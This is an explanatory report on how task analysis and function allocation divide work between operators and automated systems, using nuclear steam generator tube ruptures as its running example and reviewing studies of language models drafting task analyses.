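# Automation and Human Error: How Task Analysis Divides Responsibilities Between People and Automated Systems

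## What task analysis divides, and the errors it tries to prevent

Task analysis systematically describes the goals of work, the steps that lead to them, when each step applies, the decisions somebody has to make and the information those decisions need. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, use it to design control rooms, write procedures, plan training and decide which parts of a job people will do and which parts machines will do. This last decision, called function allocation, matters most where a machine can do nearly all of the work and a person, called the operator, has to supervise it and take over when it fails.

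A car with cruise control illustrates the basic terms of task analysis. A goal is the state of affairs that the work should bring about or maintain, and here the driver's goal is a steady, legal speed on a motorway. Car and driver together have to measure the speed, compare it with a target and adjust the engine's power as the road climbs and falls. Each of these is a function, which is something the whole system must do, regardless of which part does it. A task is what a particular person or machine does to carry out a function. The cruise control's task is to adjust the throttle, while the driver picks the target speed, watches the traffic and brakes. In an older car without cruise control, the driver works the throttle too, so the function is the same but its allocation is different.

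Authority is the power to start, stop or change an action. A basic cruise control has authority over the throttle but not the brakes, and the driver can cancel it by tapping the brake pedal. Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome. If the car runs into a lorry, the driver may have to answer for it, and perhaps the manufacturer, but not the cruise control.

Official definitions are less careful about this. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission includes both function allocation and task analysis among the twelve elements of its human factors reviews, and its reviewers use a guide by O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2012), *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance for Nuclear Power* (2025) gives the regulatory definition as assigning "responsibility for accomplishing functions" to personnel,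 to automation or to both. The international ergonomics standard, which the IADC Lexicon's *Allocation of Functions* reproduces for the drilling industry, refers only to whether humans, equipment or software will implement a function, not to who is responsible for it. The ergonomics wording is safer because a designer can give a machine a task and the authority to carry it out, but somebody still has to answer for the result. Rules of thumb such as the Fitts list, which sorts tasks by whether humans or machines do them better, don't identify that person.

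### Kinds of human error

HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, defines a human error as an action or decision that the person did not intend. A slip is an action that does not go as planned, such as reading the wrong gauge or pressing "resume" instead of "cancel" on a car's cruise control. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as leaving out a step or forgetting that the cruise control is on. In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do, but it is the wrong thing to do. For example, a driver might not brake for a queue ahead because they believe that a basic cruise control will do it. The definition fits mistakes awkwardly, since what the person did not intend is the result. HSE classes a deliberate departure from a rule, such as setting the cruise control well above the speed limit on purpose, as a violation rather than an error, and adds that most violations are well meant.

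The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Skilled people make slips and lapses on familiar tasks that need little conscious attention, so more training does not eliminate them, but a better layout of the controls makes them less likely. Training and sound procedures help prevent mistakes. Real cases can be hard to classify, and automation adds new ways to make errors. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes a tanker driver who expects to load 4,500 litres of fuel and sees the flow stop at 3,400. The driver realises that the overfill protection has activated, but he checked the compartments beforehand, so he thinks the probe may be faulty or the pump may have failed. He cannot know without another check, and he may override the protection anyway. If the compartment was already partly full, the protective device gave him the correct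 signal and overriding it is a mistake.

Errors also differ in when and where people make them. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, separated active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are immediate and usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and may lie dormant for years. Some, such as understaffing and time pressure, provoke errors in the workplace. Others leave lasting gaps in the defences, such as untrustworthy alarms or unworkable procedures. Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving, so that harm normally follows only when the holes in many slices line up.

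Here, a latent error means a mistake in design, maintenance or management that goes unnoticed until other events expose it. The term is narrower than Reason's "latent condition", which can also arise from a decision that was not a mistake. His practical point still applies to latent errors. The exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee, but people can look for latent conditions and remedy them before an accident. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, designers and managers usually have time to check their work and catch their own slips and lapses, but they still make other kinds of errors. Moving work from the control room to the design office should therefore change the mix of errors, but there is no reason to expect it to eliminate them.

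An automation-induced error is a human error that the design or behaviour of an automated system made possible or more likely. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) uses mode error as its main example. A mode error occurs when the same action or indication means different things in different modes and the person loses track of which mode the device is in. Many cruise controls, for example, store the last speed. A driver who set 110 km/h on the motorway and presses "resume" an hour later in a town will feel the car surge forward. The driver pressed the button, but the error would not have been possible if the car had not stored the speed.

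### Why "human error" is not yet an explanation

Woods and colleagues cite studies that attribute 70 to 75 percent of anaesthetic incidents to the human element, and others that attribute more than 70 percent of aviation incidents to the crew. They objected to the usual inference that people are the unreliable component and that designers should automate more of what they do, because it treats the rest of the system as fixed while tasks move from people to machines. They saw "human error" as a label for a symptom, and thought the investigation should begin there. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already argued that automation can leave operators with the hardest parts of the job.

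Their historical example dates from 1796, when the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant, Kinnebrook, because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Bessel, later compared observers and found that they differed widely. Observers had to combine the beat of a pendulum clock with the sight of a star crossing a hairline in the telescope, and people do that differently. The problem persisted after Kinnebrook's dismissal and was solved by better instruments and a different task.

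People judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly, which makes "human error" a tempting label. Woods and colleagues report that this hindsight bias persists even in people who have been warned about it. Reason made a similar argument about aviation maintenance, where assessors judged about 90 percent of quality lapses blameless.

Even so, Reason accepted that a few unsafe acts are egregious, and wrote that the operators at Chernobyl wrongly violated procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Blaming the people behind the system is also difficult, as Woods and colleagues show in a parable at the front of their book. An operator types the wrong number and a plant blows up. Critics shift the blame to the designers and managers, who protest that they could not have known the consequences and that the critics, too, have the benefit of hindsight. The critics do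 not know how to reply. A designer's error needs explaining as much as an operator's does, so tracing an accident back to its design leaves the explanation incomplete.

### A broken tube in a nuclear plant

A broken steam generator tube in a nuclear plant illustrates most of these distinctions. In a pressurised water reactor, pumps drive hot, radioactive water (the primary coolant) through the core and then through many thin metal tubes inside a steam generator. Water at lower pressure surrounds the tubes and boils, and the steam drives the turbine. The tube walls, about 1.3 mm thick at the Ginna plant in New York State, separate the two bodies of water. When a tube breaks, the pressure difference forces radioactive coolant into the steam side. From there it can reach the open air through relief valves or the condenser's exhaust, bypassing the containment building around the reactor.

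*Steam Generator Tube Failures*, a 1996 report for the NRC by MacDonald, Shah and colleagues, reviewed ten tube ruptures with leaks of between 425 and 2,900 litres a minute. In every case the operators cooled the plant down properly and the releases were well below regulatory limits. These cases are useful because automatic systems, people and physical processes each handle part of the response, and because the ten crews differed so much in how quickly they acted.

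The reactor has to trip, meaning that control rods go into the core and stop the chain reaction. Somebody has to work out which steam generator is leaking and isolate it by closing the valves that let steam out and feedwater in. The core still gives off heat after the trip, so cooling has to continue through the intact generators. Even after isolation, coolant keeps flowing through the broken tube until the pressure on the two sides is equal. The table compares the usual division of this work with the events at Ginna on 25 January 1982, the largest leak of the ten.

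| Function | Who or what usually performs it | Ginna, 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the chain reaction | Automatic trip, with the operator as backup | Automatic, at 3 minutes |
| Replace lost coolant | Automatic safety injection pumps, which the operator later stops | Started at 3 minutes; operators first stopped them at 1 h 13 min |
| Identify the leaking generator | Operator, from radiation monitors and water levels | Operators confirmed it with a radiation survey of the steam line |
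| Isolate it | Operator, following a procedure | 15 minutes |
| Carry heat away from the core | Pumps or natural circulation, while the operator releases steam from an intact generator | Natural circulation for almost 2 hours |
| Equalise the pressures | Operator | 3 h 2 min |

An NRC staff review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), uses the same event to illustrate allocation. In its account, the reactor will probably trip automatically, and the operator trips it if that fails. The operator then isolates the generator, and natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cooler water sinks without a pump, cools the core. In the historical events, automatic systems tripped the reactors at Prairie Island, Ginna and Mihama, but operators tripped them at North Anna, McGuire and Palo Verde. Natural circulation also only moves the water. At Ginna, heat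 left the plant because operators were releasing steam from the intact generator, and MacDonald and colleagues call the process slow. The NRC review adds that a maintenance error, such as leaving a bypass valve closed, could impair natural circulation, so this step also depends on people's earlier work.

Automatic systems can also work against the operators. Safety injection at Ginna kept the core supplied with water, as its designers intended. But it also held the coolant pressure above the pressure in the damaged generator, so coolant kept flowing through the break and a safety valve lifted. The operators had to stop the pumps to prevent further releases. Keeping water in the core conflicted with keeping radioactivity in the plant, and people had to balance the two.

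Much of the response to a steam generator tube rupture depends on identifying the ruptured generator. This is the second step in one US plant's 42-page emergency procedure, *Steam Generator Tube Rupture*. Some crews in the historical cases recognised a rupture within about a minute, while others took half an hour or more.

Latent errors were common in these events. At Prairie Island, cleaning crews had left a steel spring about 22 cm long inside the generator, apparently by March 1976, and it rubbed against a tube until the tube burst in October 1979. At Fort Calhoun, the inspection data of March 1984 showed a defect through 99 percent of a tube's wall, but analysts missed it, and the tube failed in May. At Mihama in 1991, the crew tried to lower the pressure with two relief valves, but neither opened because an operator had wrongly closed a valve in the air supply to both before the plant's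 last startup.

The March 1993 tube rupture at Palo Verde is the hardest case to classify. The crew first suspected equipment that had gone into service four hours earlier. The best evidence of a tube rupture comes from radiation monitors on the condenser exhaust and on the blowdown lines, which drain water from the steam generators. The exhaust monitor was defective. Thirteen minutes into the event, the safety systems started and automatically shut the blowdown lines, cutting off the flow that the other monitors needed. The diagnostic flowchart used only current readings, not earlier alarms, and led the crew to a general recovery procedure. They reopened the lines at 46 minutes, confirmed the rupture at 57 minutes, and isolated the damaged generator after 2 hours and 54 minutes.

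The operators were slow that morning, as MacDonald and colleagues say, but the paper also cites the faulty alarms, the flowchart and the crew's preconceptions. The automatic closure of the lines made the right diagnosis harder to reach, so the delay was partly automation-induced. The closure does not explain all of the delay, because the blowdown monitors had not alarmed in the minutes before the lines shut either.

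An engineer who wanted to prevent a repeat could automate the diagnosis, redesign the flowchart, or keep the blowdown lines open for longer. How should designers choose among such divisions of the work, and how have their past choices gone wrong? Do the answers change for self-configuring systems, which choose and adjust their own settings to meet goals that people give them? IBM promoted such systems as "autonomic computing", partly to prevent errors by human administrators.

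## Breaking the work down into goals and tasks

To prevent another delay like Palo Verde's, an engineer could use hierarchical task analysis, which starts from the goals of the work. Starting from a list of everything the operators do, and asking which items a computer could take over, would carry the existing division of work into the new design. John Annett, Keith Duncan and their colleagues developed hierarchical task analysis in the 1960s to plan training in steel and petrochemical plants. Analysts of work had relied on time-and-motion studies for half a century, but automation was replacing physical effort with the mental effort of watching and controlling machinery, which a record of movements does not capture.

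### Goals, operations and plans

The analyst first states the top goal as a condition that can be checked, such as "core cool and no coolant escaping", rather than as an activity, such as "operate the relief valves". Annett (2003) explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* that a list of actions without their purposes can mislead, because people doing complex work reach the same goal by different routes on different occasions. He advises analysts to ask designers, managers and operators what evidence would show that the goal had been reached, and what would happen if it were not. If they cannot say, they are unclear about what the system is for, and the rest of the analysis is in doubt.

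The analyst then splits the goal into subgoals, which must not overlap and must together cover the whole goal. Each subgoal needs an input (the conditions that call for action), an action, and feedback that shows when to stop. Annett calls this unit an operation. In the standard example, a person hammering a nail checks whether it is flush, hits it if not, and checks again. A thermostat works the same way, so either a person or a machine can carry out an operation. Annett thinks analysts tend to neglect feedback, partly because people write instructions in the form "do x" instead of "achieve state x". In a chemical plant, for instance, the effect of lowering a vessel's temperature may not show until a later laboratory test.

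A plan is the rule for when and in what order to pursue the subgoals. The most common kind is a fixed sequence. Another kind involves a choice. For example, a supermarket cashier enters a price one way if the goods are loose and another way if the bar code is missing. A third kind requires two or more operations at once. The errors people make depend on the kind of plan. They forget steps in long sequences that they seldom practise, apply the wrong rule when they have to choose, and become distracted or overloaded when they do several things together.

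Analysts also have to look for problems and propose remedies, which separates analysis from description. Annett reproduces an analysis of the cashier's job in which one operation is to refer difficulties to a supervisor. In a note beside it, the analyst points out that supervisors are not always at their desks and suggests a review of how cashiers reach them. Analysts take drafts back to the people who know the work, who often remember at this stage that events do not always follow the standard order.

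### Where to stop

An analyst could keep splitting operations forever. Closing a valve involves finding a switch, which involves reading a label. Annett and Duncan's rule, published in 1967, is to stop when the probability of inadequate performance multiplied by its cost (p × c) is acceptable.

In a hypothetical plant, crews fail to close a particular valve in time once in 1,000 tube ruptures, and each failure costs $10 million. The expected cost is $10,000 per rupture, which the plant's owner may accept. If crews fail to identify the leaking generator in time once in 20 ruptures, at the same cost per failure, the expected cost is $500,000 per rupture, and the analyst should examine the steps within that operation to find the cause.

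The method concentrates on large sources of error for a statistical reason, which Annett credits to Alphonse Chapanis. If the errors of a system's components are uncorrelated, their variances add. Two components whose errors have standard deviations of 4 and 3 therefore produce a total standard deviation of 5, the square root of 16 + 9. Halving the larger one reduces the total to about 3.6, while halving the smaller one reduces it only to about 4.3.

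Analysts often have to guess p and c. The rule can also mislead analysts who apply it mechanically. If they split an operation that fails 5 percent of the time into ten equally risky parts, each part fails about 0.5 percent of the time. Every part may now pass the test, although the work has not improved. The acceptable figure therefore has to be lower for smaller parts. Alternatively, the analyst can keep dividing the operation until the source of error is clear enough to suggest a remedy, which Annett regards as the obvious reason to stop.

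The right level of detail also depends on the purpose of the analysis. A training course for novices needs more detail than a review of new equipment for experienced staff. Designers who have not yet chosen the equipment can stop at a level that specifies what has to happen but not who or what will do it. This level suits decisions about how to allocate tasks between people and automated systems.

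### The tube rupture in a table

The table applies the method to a broken steam generator tube. It is a simplified illustration, not a plant procedure, and no row names a person or a machine. By convention, the top goal is number 0, and each further digit marks a lower level. The last column gives the plan for each goal that has subgoals and, for the other goals, the feedback that shows the goal has been met.

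| No. | Goal | Plan, or sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Core cool and no radioactive coolant escaping | Plan 0: start 3 as soon as a leak is suspected. Do 1 when a trip is needed, then 2 throughout. After 3, do 4, then 5. |
| 1 | Chain reaction stopped | Control rods in, reactor power falling |
| 2 | Core covered with water and cooled | Plan 2: 2.1 and 2.2 in parallel. 2.1 ends with 5.3. |
| 2.1 | Lost coolant replaced | Water level in the primary system steady or rising |
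| 2.2 | Heat removed through an intact generator | Coolant temperature falling |
| 3 | Leaking generator identified | Plan 3: 3.1, then 3.2. If 3.2 is inconclusive, 3.3. |
| 3.1 | Broken tube distinguished from other faults | Plan 3.1: 3.1.1 and 3.1.2 in either order, then 3.1.3. |
| 3.1.1 | Radiation monitors working | Each monitor responds to a test |
| 3.1.2 | Steam-side samples reaching the monitors | Flow present in the lines that feed them |
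| 3.1.3 | Current readings and earlier alarms weighed together | Broken tube confirmed or ruled out |
| 3.2 | Generators compared | One has higher radiation, or a water level that rises unexpectedly |
| 3.3 | Further evidence obtained | Result of a radiation survey or water sample |
| 4 | Leaking generator isolated | Plan 4: 4.1 and 4.2 in either order. |
| 4.1 | Steam outlets closed | No steam leaving |
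| 4.2 | Feedwater supply closed | No feedwater entering |
| 5 | Flow through the broken tube stopped | Plan 5: 5.1, then 5.2, repeating both as needed. When the core has a safe margin of water and cooling, 5.3, then 5.4. If the margin is lost, return to 2.1. |
| 5.1 | Coolant cooled further | Target temperature reached |
| 5.2 | Coolant pressure lowered | Pressure close to that of the leaking generator |
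| 5.3 | Emergency water injection stopped | No injection flow, and the core's margin holding |
| 5.4 | Pressures kept equal | Water level in the leaking generator steady |

Identification is broken down to a third level because past crews varied so much in how long they took to do it. Its three lowest rows correspond to the defective monitor, the closed blowdown lines and the flowchart without earlier alarms at Palo Verde. The plans also show a conflict between goals 2 and 3, which run in parallel. The safety systems that served goal 2 cut off the flow that operation 3.1.2 requires. An analyst who had asked what input each operation needs could have noticed this before any tube broke.

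These rows are easy to write after the event. As a safeguard, Annett recommends asking at each operation what might happen as well as what should happen, and consulting as many independent sources as possible, including manuals, accident records and experienced operators. This makes an analyst more likely to find such a conflict in advance, but does not guarantee it.

### Judgements inside a single row

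Row 3.1.3 is only one line long, but it covers the hardest part of the diagnosis. IEEE's *Task Analysis* notes that a hierarchical analysis is limited to recording what operators do, while cognitive task analysis documents how they know what to do.

Asking operators directly is not always enough. Annett describes skilled operators who could not say which cues they used to make an important decision. Researchers ran an experiment that blocked one source of information after another and found that the operators were unconsciously relying on the sound of the machinery instead of the sight of the product.

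Cognitive task analysis is a family of techniques for drawing out this sort of knowledge. One of the best known, the critical decision method, reconstructs a real and difficult incident with somebody who handled it. The interviewer asks for the story, builds a timeline, returns to each point where the person made a judgement, and finally asks how things might have gone differently. For a tube rupture, typical questions would be:

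- What did you see or hear that first made you suspect a leak?
- What else could have explained those readings?
- What were you trying to achieve at that moment?
- Did the situation remind you of an earlier one?
- Which other actions did you consider, and why did you reject them?
- What might a less experienced operator have missed?

The answers matter for allocation as well as for training. Kovesdi (2022), in *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, recommends the method as a source of knowledge for assigning functions to people or automation. If operators identify a rupture partly by recalling which equipment entered service that morning, a diagnostic computer that receives only radiation readings will lack that knowledge. At Palo Verde, however, this knowledge led the crew towards the wrong equipment.

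This method is worth the effort when a row has a high p × c and experts handle it noticeably better than novices. A single interview may take a couple of hours, and analyzing the transcript usually takes longer. Finding suitable people to interview is often the bigger problem, because few operators have ever faced a tube rupture. Analysts may have to rely on simulator sessions or smaller leaks instead, and on people whose memories of their decisions are influenced by knowing the outcome.

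### Situations that nobody foresaw

Both methods describe work that somebody has already done or can imagine doing. Work domain analysis instead describes the system in which people work, including its purposes, equipment and underlying physical principles. It is like a map, whereas a task analysis is like directions for one route. Work domain analysis is the first phase of cognitive work analysis, a larger method whose later phases cover decisions, strategies, cooperation and skills.

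The usual form of a work domain analysis is an abstraction hierarchy, with the system's purposes at the top and physical objects at the bottom. An analyst moves up from an item to see why it is there, and down to see how the plant can achieve it. For row 5.2 and the two relief valves that failed to open at Mihama, an abstraction hierarchy would list every means of lowering the pressure, such as spraying cooler water into the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure. It would also show that both relief valves depended on a single air supply, without the analyst having to predict that somebody would leave the air valve closed.

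Because a work domain analysis is so general, it does not specify what to do first. The effort it takes grows quickly with the size of the plant, and it relies heavily on design documents and on engineers who understand the equipment. It makes most sense for complex systems in which people will have to improvise, and analysts can restrict it to one part of the plant, such as pressure control. For the tube rupture, analysts could reasonably combine a hierarchical analysis of the whole response, critical decision interviews about row 3.1.3, and a work domain analysis of cooling and pressure control.

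An analysis can also use the methods together. *Performance Analysis Technique* (2026) combines hierarchical task analysis with the abstraction hierarchy to compare written procedures with the way people actually work. It demonstrates the technique on a procedure for flushing a column in a separation system, showing where workers departed from the written steps and how they adapted. An analysis based only on the written procedure would miss those adaptations, and automation designed from it might block them.

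*TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) criticises successive generations of methods for estimating human error because they model one operator carrying out a predefined task. They largely leave out communication, differences in rank and the suppression of dissent, although these have contributed to major nuclear accidents. The criticism applies to a table like the one above, which would look the same whether or not a junior operator was willing to contradict the supervisor.

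Hierarchical task analysis can cover some of this. Annett and his colleagues adapted it for a warship's anti-submarine team by adding notes on teamwork to each operation. For example, when a sonar contact might be a submarine, the team has to check whether it is a known rock, wreck or pipeline. The notes record who passes the information to whom, who plots the position and who reports back, and they define the operation as successful only if the team resolves conflicting reports. The analyst has to know who is on the team to write such notes, so they belong to a later stage than the table.

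### Why the analysis comes both before and after allocation

The nuclear regulator's review model appears to place task analysis after the allocation of functions. As O'Hara and colleagues describe it, designers start with the plant's goals, divide them into functions, and allocate these to people and systems. They then analyse the tasks that have fallen to people to find out which alarms, displays and controls each task needs. After that, they arrange the tasks into jobs and check that the workload of each position is acceptable.

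Annett lists the allocation of functions among the questions that hierarchical task analysis can help answer. He cites a 1982 study of air traffic control in which Crawley stopped the analysis at tasks that controllers could readily recognise and judge. This analysis was needed before the controllers could say which tasks they found especially demanding or satisfying, and their views then gave a basis for considering automation.

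The disagreement is largely about words. If "task" means what a particular person or machine does, nobody can analyse the tasks until the functions have been allocated. But the tube rupture table contains goals and functions, which exist under any allocation. O'Hara and colleagues call this kind of breakdown functional analysis and put it before allocation.

Designers need the early pass because they cannot allocate a function sensibly without knowing what triggers it, what information it requires and what has to happen at the same time. They can then take the table's rows through an ordered set of allocation questions. The later pass is necessary because the allocation creates work that was not in the table. If a computer takes over row 3.1, for example, the operator no longer has to weigh the readings, but now has to notice the computer's diagnosis, judge whether it is plausible, and decide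 what to do if a monitor contradicts it. Each of these tasks needs its own input, feedback and place on a display. The analyst can then list the likely errors beside each task.

Designers may also find in the later pass that the allocation was bad, for instance because checking the computer takes as long as making the diagnosis. They then have to allocate the tasks again, which the regulator's guidance allows, according to Kovesdi's summary. A later pass can also lead to more automation. Annett cites an analysis of a newly commissioned nuclear power station that identified 56 critical tasks to assess the workload. The designers addressed the problems with a mix of better interfaces, staffing levels and automation.

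At an existing plant, the early analysis must also cover current practice. Kovesdi points out that most guidance assumes designers are creating an entirely new system, whereas a plant replacing its controls must often choose from a few commercial systems that allow only certain configurations. The consultancy Human Reliability recommends studying the work as people actually do it before extending the hierarchy to show the responsibilities of humans and AI systems. Otherwise, it argues, designers may automate an idealised version of the job and obstruct the informal practices that keep it safe.

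### Would another analyst produce the same table?

Annett acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on how closely analysts using the method agree with each other. The studies he reviews mostly measure the quality of analyses instead, and he reports no coefficient of agreement.

In one experiment, Patrick, Gregov and Halliday trained a small group of students to split up operations, define them by their objectives, apply the p × c rule and draw the diagrams and tables. The students then analysed either painting a door or making a cup of tea, and the researchers scored their analyses on 13 criteria. The students did poorly, especially at constructing an adequate hierarchy. Others from the same population did better after improved training, though problems remained. Two analyses could meet all 13 criteria and still divide the work differently, so the experiment doesn't establish how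 well analysts agree. Still, people who have trouble constructing a hierarchy for such simple tasks would probably not agree on one for a complex system such as a reactor.

Task analyses by professionals vary as well. Ainsworth and Marshall surveyed 30 task analyses from the defence industry and found that only half specified a stopping rule and a third used no diagrams. Only a minority reported their recommendations and how they had arrived at them. The most insightful analyses seemed to come from the people with the most experience in human factors.

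Thorough analysis takes time, which may explain some of the shortcuts. Stanton and Stevenage gave nine engineering students up to four hours of training and practice in 11 common methods, and a week later asked them to evaluate a car radio with each. Hierarchical task analysis took the longest. A study of nine students and a car radio is weak evidence of how long it would take to analyse a power station, but a separate survey of professional ergonomists, with a low response rate, also found that the method needs more training and practice than most.

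Annett addresses the problem of reliability by cross-checking sources and returning to the stakeholders until they agree. For the rows with the highest p × c, it would also be sensible for two analysts to work independently and then compare their tables. Showing that the analysis was right requires testing whether its recommendations improve performance, since even perfect agreement would not show this. Annett says that such results are "rarely, if ever, reported".

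### Drafts by language models

Language models can already reduce the time experts spend on a structured analysis. In *Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model Approach*, Dass, Puri and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 to draft 23 models of skills from a graduate course on AI. Each model sets out the goals of a skill, the methods for reaching them and the concepts involved, much as a task analysis does. Experts had needed six to seven hours to build each model. Correcting a draft instead cut their time by 50 to 70 percent, which implies roughly two to three and a half hours per model.

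In an example built around a fictional chemistry professor, the draft's account of the goals was comparatively strong, although some of its conditions failed in unusual cases. The methods needed more work because they lacked basic operations and some of the transitions between steps. Correcting a mistake in a goal also meant correcting everything that referred to it. In hierarchical task analysis terms, the model was better at goals than at plans, so reviewers should probably spend most of their time on the plans.

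Other researchers start from recordings of work instead of documents. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, gave GPT-5.4 screenshots, mouse movements and keystrokes, and had it work out a hierarchy of goals and the order in which people pursued them. Their human data consisted of 42.8 hours of recordings from 38 sessions on 15 tasks. The system recovered 74.9 percent of the observed steps, compared with 30.3 percent for the best competing method. The researchers also cut up sessions and shuffled the pieces to imitate people switching between tasks. The system grouped the pieces by task with an agreement score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

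A recording shows only the steps someone took, not what they would have done in other circumstances. Jiang and colleagues therefore left out conditional plans ("if x, do this; if y, do that") and kept only sequences and repetitions. This may not matter much for routine office work. The tube rupture table, however, includes a conditional instruction to seek further evidence if the comparison is inconclusive, which a recording of a smooth response would not contain.

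Models have also done well at the interpretive work that cognitive task analysis requires. *Comparison of human and AI-driven interview data analysis in industrial work context* compares two analyses of interviews with five workers who had used a crane for a lifting task. Two human factors researchers, each with over 20 years of experience in user studies, analysed the interviews first, and ChatGPT 5 Pro then analysed them following the same specifications. The key findings were largely the same, though some differed.

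*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compares two ways of capturing what expert tutors know, using each to guide GPT-4o's responses to students' mistakes. Guidance that researchers developed by interviewing expert tutors raised the mean score of the responses by 0.47 points. Guidance that the model itself extracted from tutoring conversations, which showed how novices and experts responded, raised it by 0.72. Where an organisation has recordings of experts at work, interviews may not be the best way to discover what they know. Recordings of nuclear operators' simulator sessions might be useful in the same way, but a result from tutoring may not carry over to them.

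The test closest to the tube rupture table was less encouraging. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, to write two tube rupture scenarios and analyse the operators' possible failures. They specified an NRC method but supplied no plant data or procedures. Two experts in the method reviewed the result.

The scenarios were technically coherent, though some of the pressure settings may have come from different plant designs. But the model listed six possible failures without first producing the narrative, timeline and task analysis that the method requires. The experts objected that it had divided the work too finely, though they did not call the six failures incorrect. The model treated cooling and depressurising (5.1 and 5.2 in the table) as separate events, whereas analysts commonly combine them because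 crews alternate between the two and each affects the other. It also listed stopping the water injection and preventing an overfilled generator separately, although the experts considered both part of the combined cooling and depressurising event. These errors concern how operations fit together, as do many of those in the chemistry example.

In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) blames open-ended instructions for much of the trouble. He proposes that the language model complete one small step at a time, cite an approved source for every fact about the plant, and stop when a source is missing. He illustrates this with a tube rupture but reports no test results. In the example, the model must request evidence, such as the alarm list, the procedure or a simulator log, before stating that operators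 will detect abnormal radiation.

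## Deciding which functions go to people and which to machines

The table for the tube rupture lists what has to happen, but not who or what will do it. Designers could assign each function to people or machines according to which performs it better, automate everything possible and leave the rest to the operators, or choose the cheapest arrangement. Each of these rules makes some sense, but none is enough on its own.

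### Whichever does it better

The American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a 1951 report on air traffic control with eleven statements comparing people and machines. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. Designers turned this "Fitts list" into a rule for allocating functions. Under that rule, a machine would trip the reactor after a tube rupture and the operators would diagnose the problem, much as in most plants.

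Kovesdi collects the standard criticisms of the 1951 list: many functions need people and machines to cooperate, performance depends on the circumstances, and the list is out of date.

Jordan (1963), in *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems*, objected to comparing people with machines. To make the comparison, an engineer has to describe the person's work in a machine's terms, such as speed and accuracy. But once engineers can describe work that exactly, they can usually build a machine that does it better. Jordan proposed treating people and machines as complementary instead. People are flexible but inconsistent, whereas the machines of his day were consistent but inflexible, so each could make up for the other's weakness. This is a better aim than comparison, but it does not tell a designer whether a person or a machine should do a particular task, such as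 closing a valve.

In *The Fiction of Function Allocation*, Fuld (1993) doubted that designers divide functions between people and machines the way textbooks describe. Engineers seldom start with unassigned functions because they usually adapt an earlier design, whose equipment already determines most of what people will do.

De Winter and Dodou (2014) defended the list in *Why the Fitts List Has Persisted Throughout the History of Function Allocation*. They assessed it by criteria for scientific theories, such as plausibility, simplicity and generality, and concluded that it captures the most important regularity of automation, which is that machines take over functions they perform better than people. Comparing performance gives a good reason to reject a machine that does worse than the person it would replace, but a weaker reason to install one that does better, because the comparison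 leaves out what happens to the rest of the person's job.

The better choice for a function on the list can also change over time. In 1951, perceiving patterns counted as a human strength. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, the review by NRC staff, found broad agreement in the later literature that machines should handle perception and identification while people keep the decisions, because machines cannot develop judgement and expertise. But the review also notes that AI now matches or beats people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human, so decisions may eventually move to machines too. Designers can keep the principle behind the list, but they need to test each machine on the function it would perform, and test again when the machine changes.

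### Automating everything possible, or choosing the cheapest

The NRC commissioned a more systematic method in the early 1980s. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983, NUREG/CR-3331) reported that designers at the time usually automated whatever was easy to automate, including tasks that people might do better, and tended not to automate the tasks that burdened operators most. Critics call this the leftover problem, because operators get whatever tasks remain, whether or not they form a sensible job.

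Automating one task can make the tasks left to people harder, as an example from the report shows. An automatic controller keeps the water in the pressuriser at a set level. When a small leak begins, the controller replaces the lost water from the reserves. Since the level hardly changes, the operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds. The operator's first response is then to increase the flow from the reserves, which are already empty. Noticing leaks was left to the operator because keeping the level steady was the part that was easy to automate, but the controller prevented the drop in level that would have revealed the leak.

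Pulliam and colleagues thought machines should do as much of a plant's work as possible, since the purpose of machines is to relieve people of work. But they objected that designers considered only whether a function could be automated.

The cheapest arrangement is easier to defend to the people paying for it, but a supplier's quotation leaves out the cost of errors. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that crews fail to identify the leaking generator in 1 of every 20 ruptures, and that each failure costs $10 million. A plant that expects one rupture per century would then lose an average of $200,000 to these failures over 40 years. An automated diagnosis that prevented them all would be worth up to that amount, even if leaving the job to the operators appeared to cost nothing.

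The savings can also disappear later. Pulliam and colleagues warned that when a project runs short of money, managers tend to cut training and simulators before hardware. The finished plant may then have controls designed for a better-trained crew than the one operating them, which is a latent error. They advised designers to count costs over the plant's whole life, and to let cost decide only between otherwise acceptable arrangements.

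### Rating people and machines separately

Comparing people with machines shows which would perform a function better, but not whether either would perform it well enough. Pulliam and colleagues therefore rated each function twice, once for how well people would perform it and once for how well a machine would. The two ratings place the function on a chart, which the table simplifies.

| | People would perform unacceptably | People would perform acceptably |
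|---|---|---|
| **A machine would perform acceptably** | Automate | Choose whichever is clearly better; if they are close, use other criteria |
| **A machine would perform unacceptably** | Redesign the function | Give it to people |

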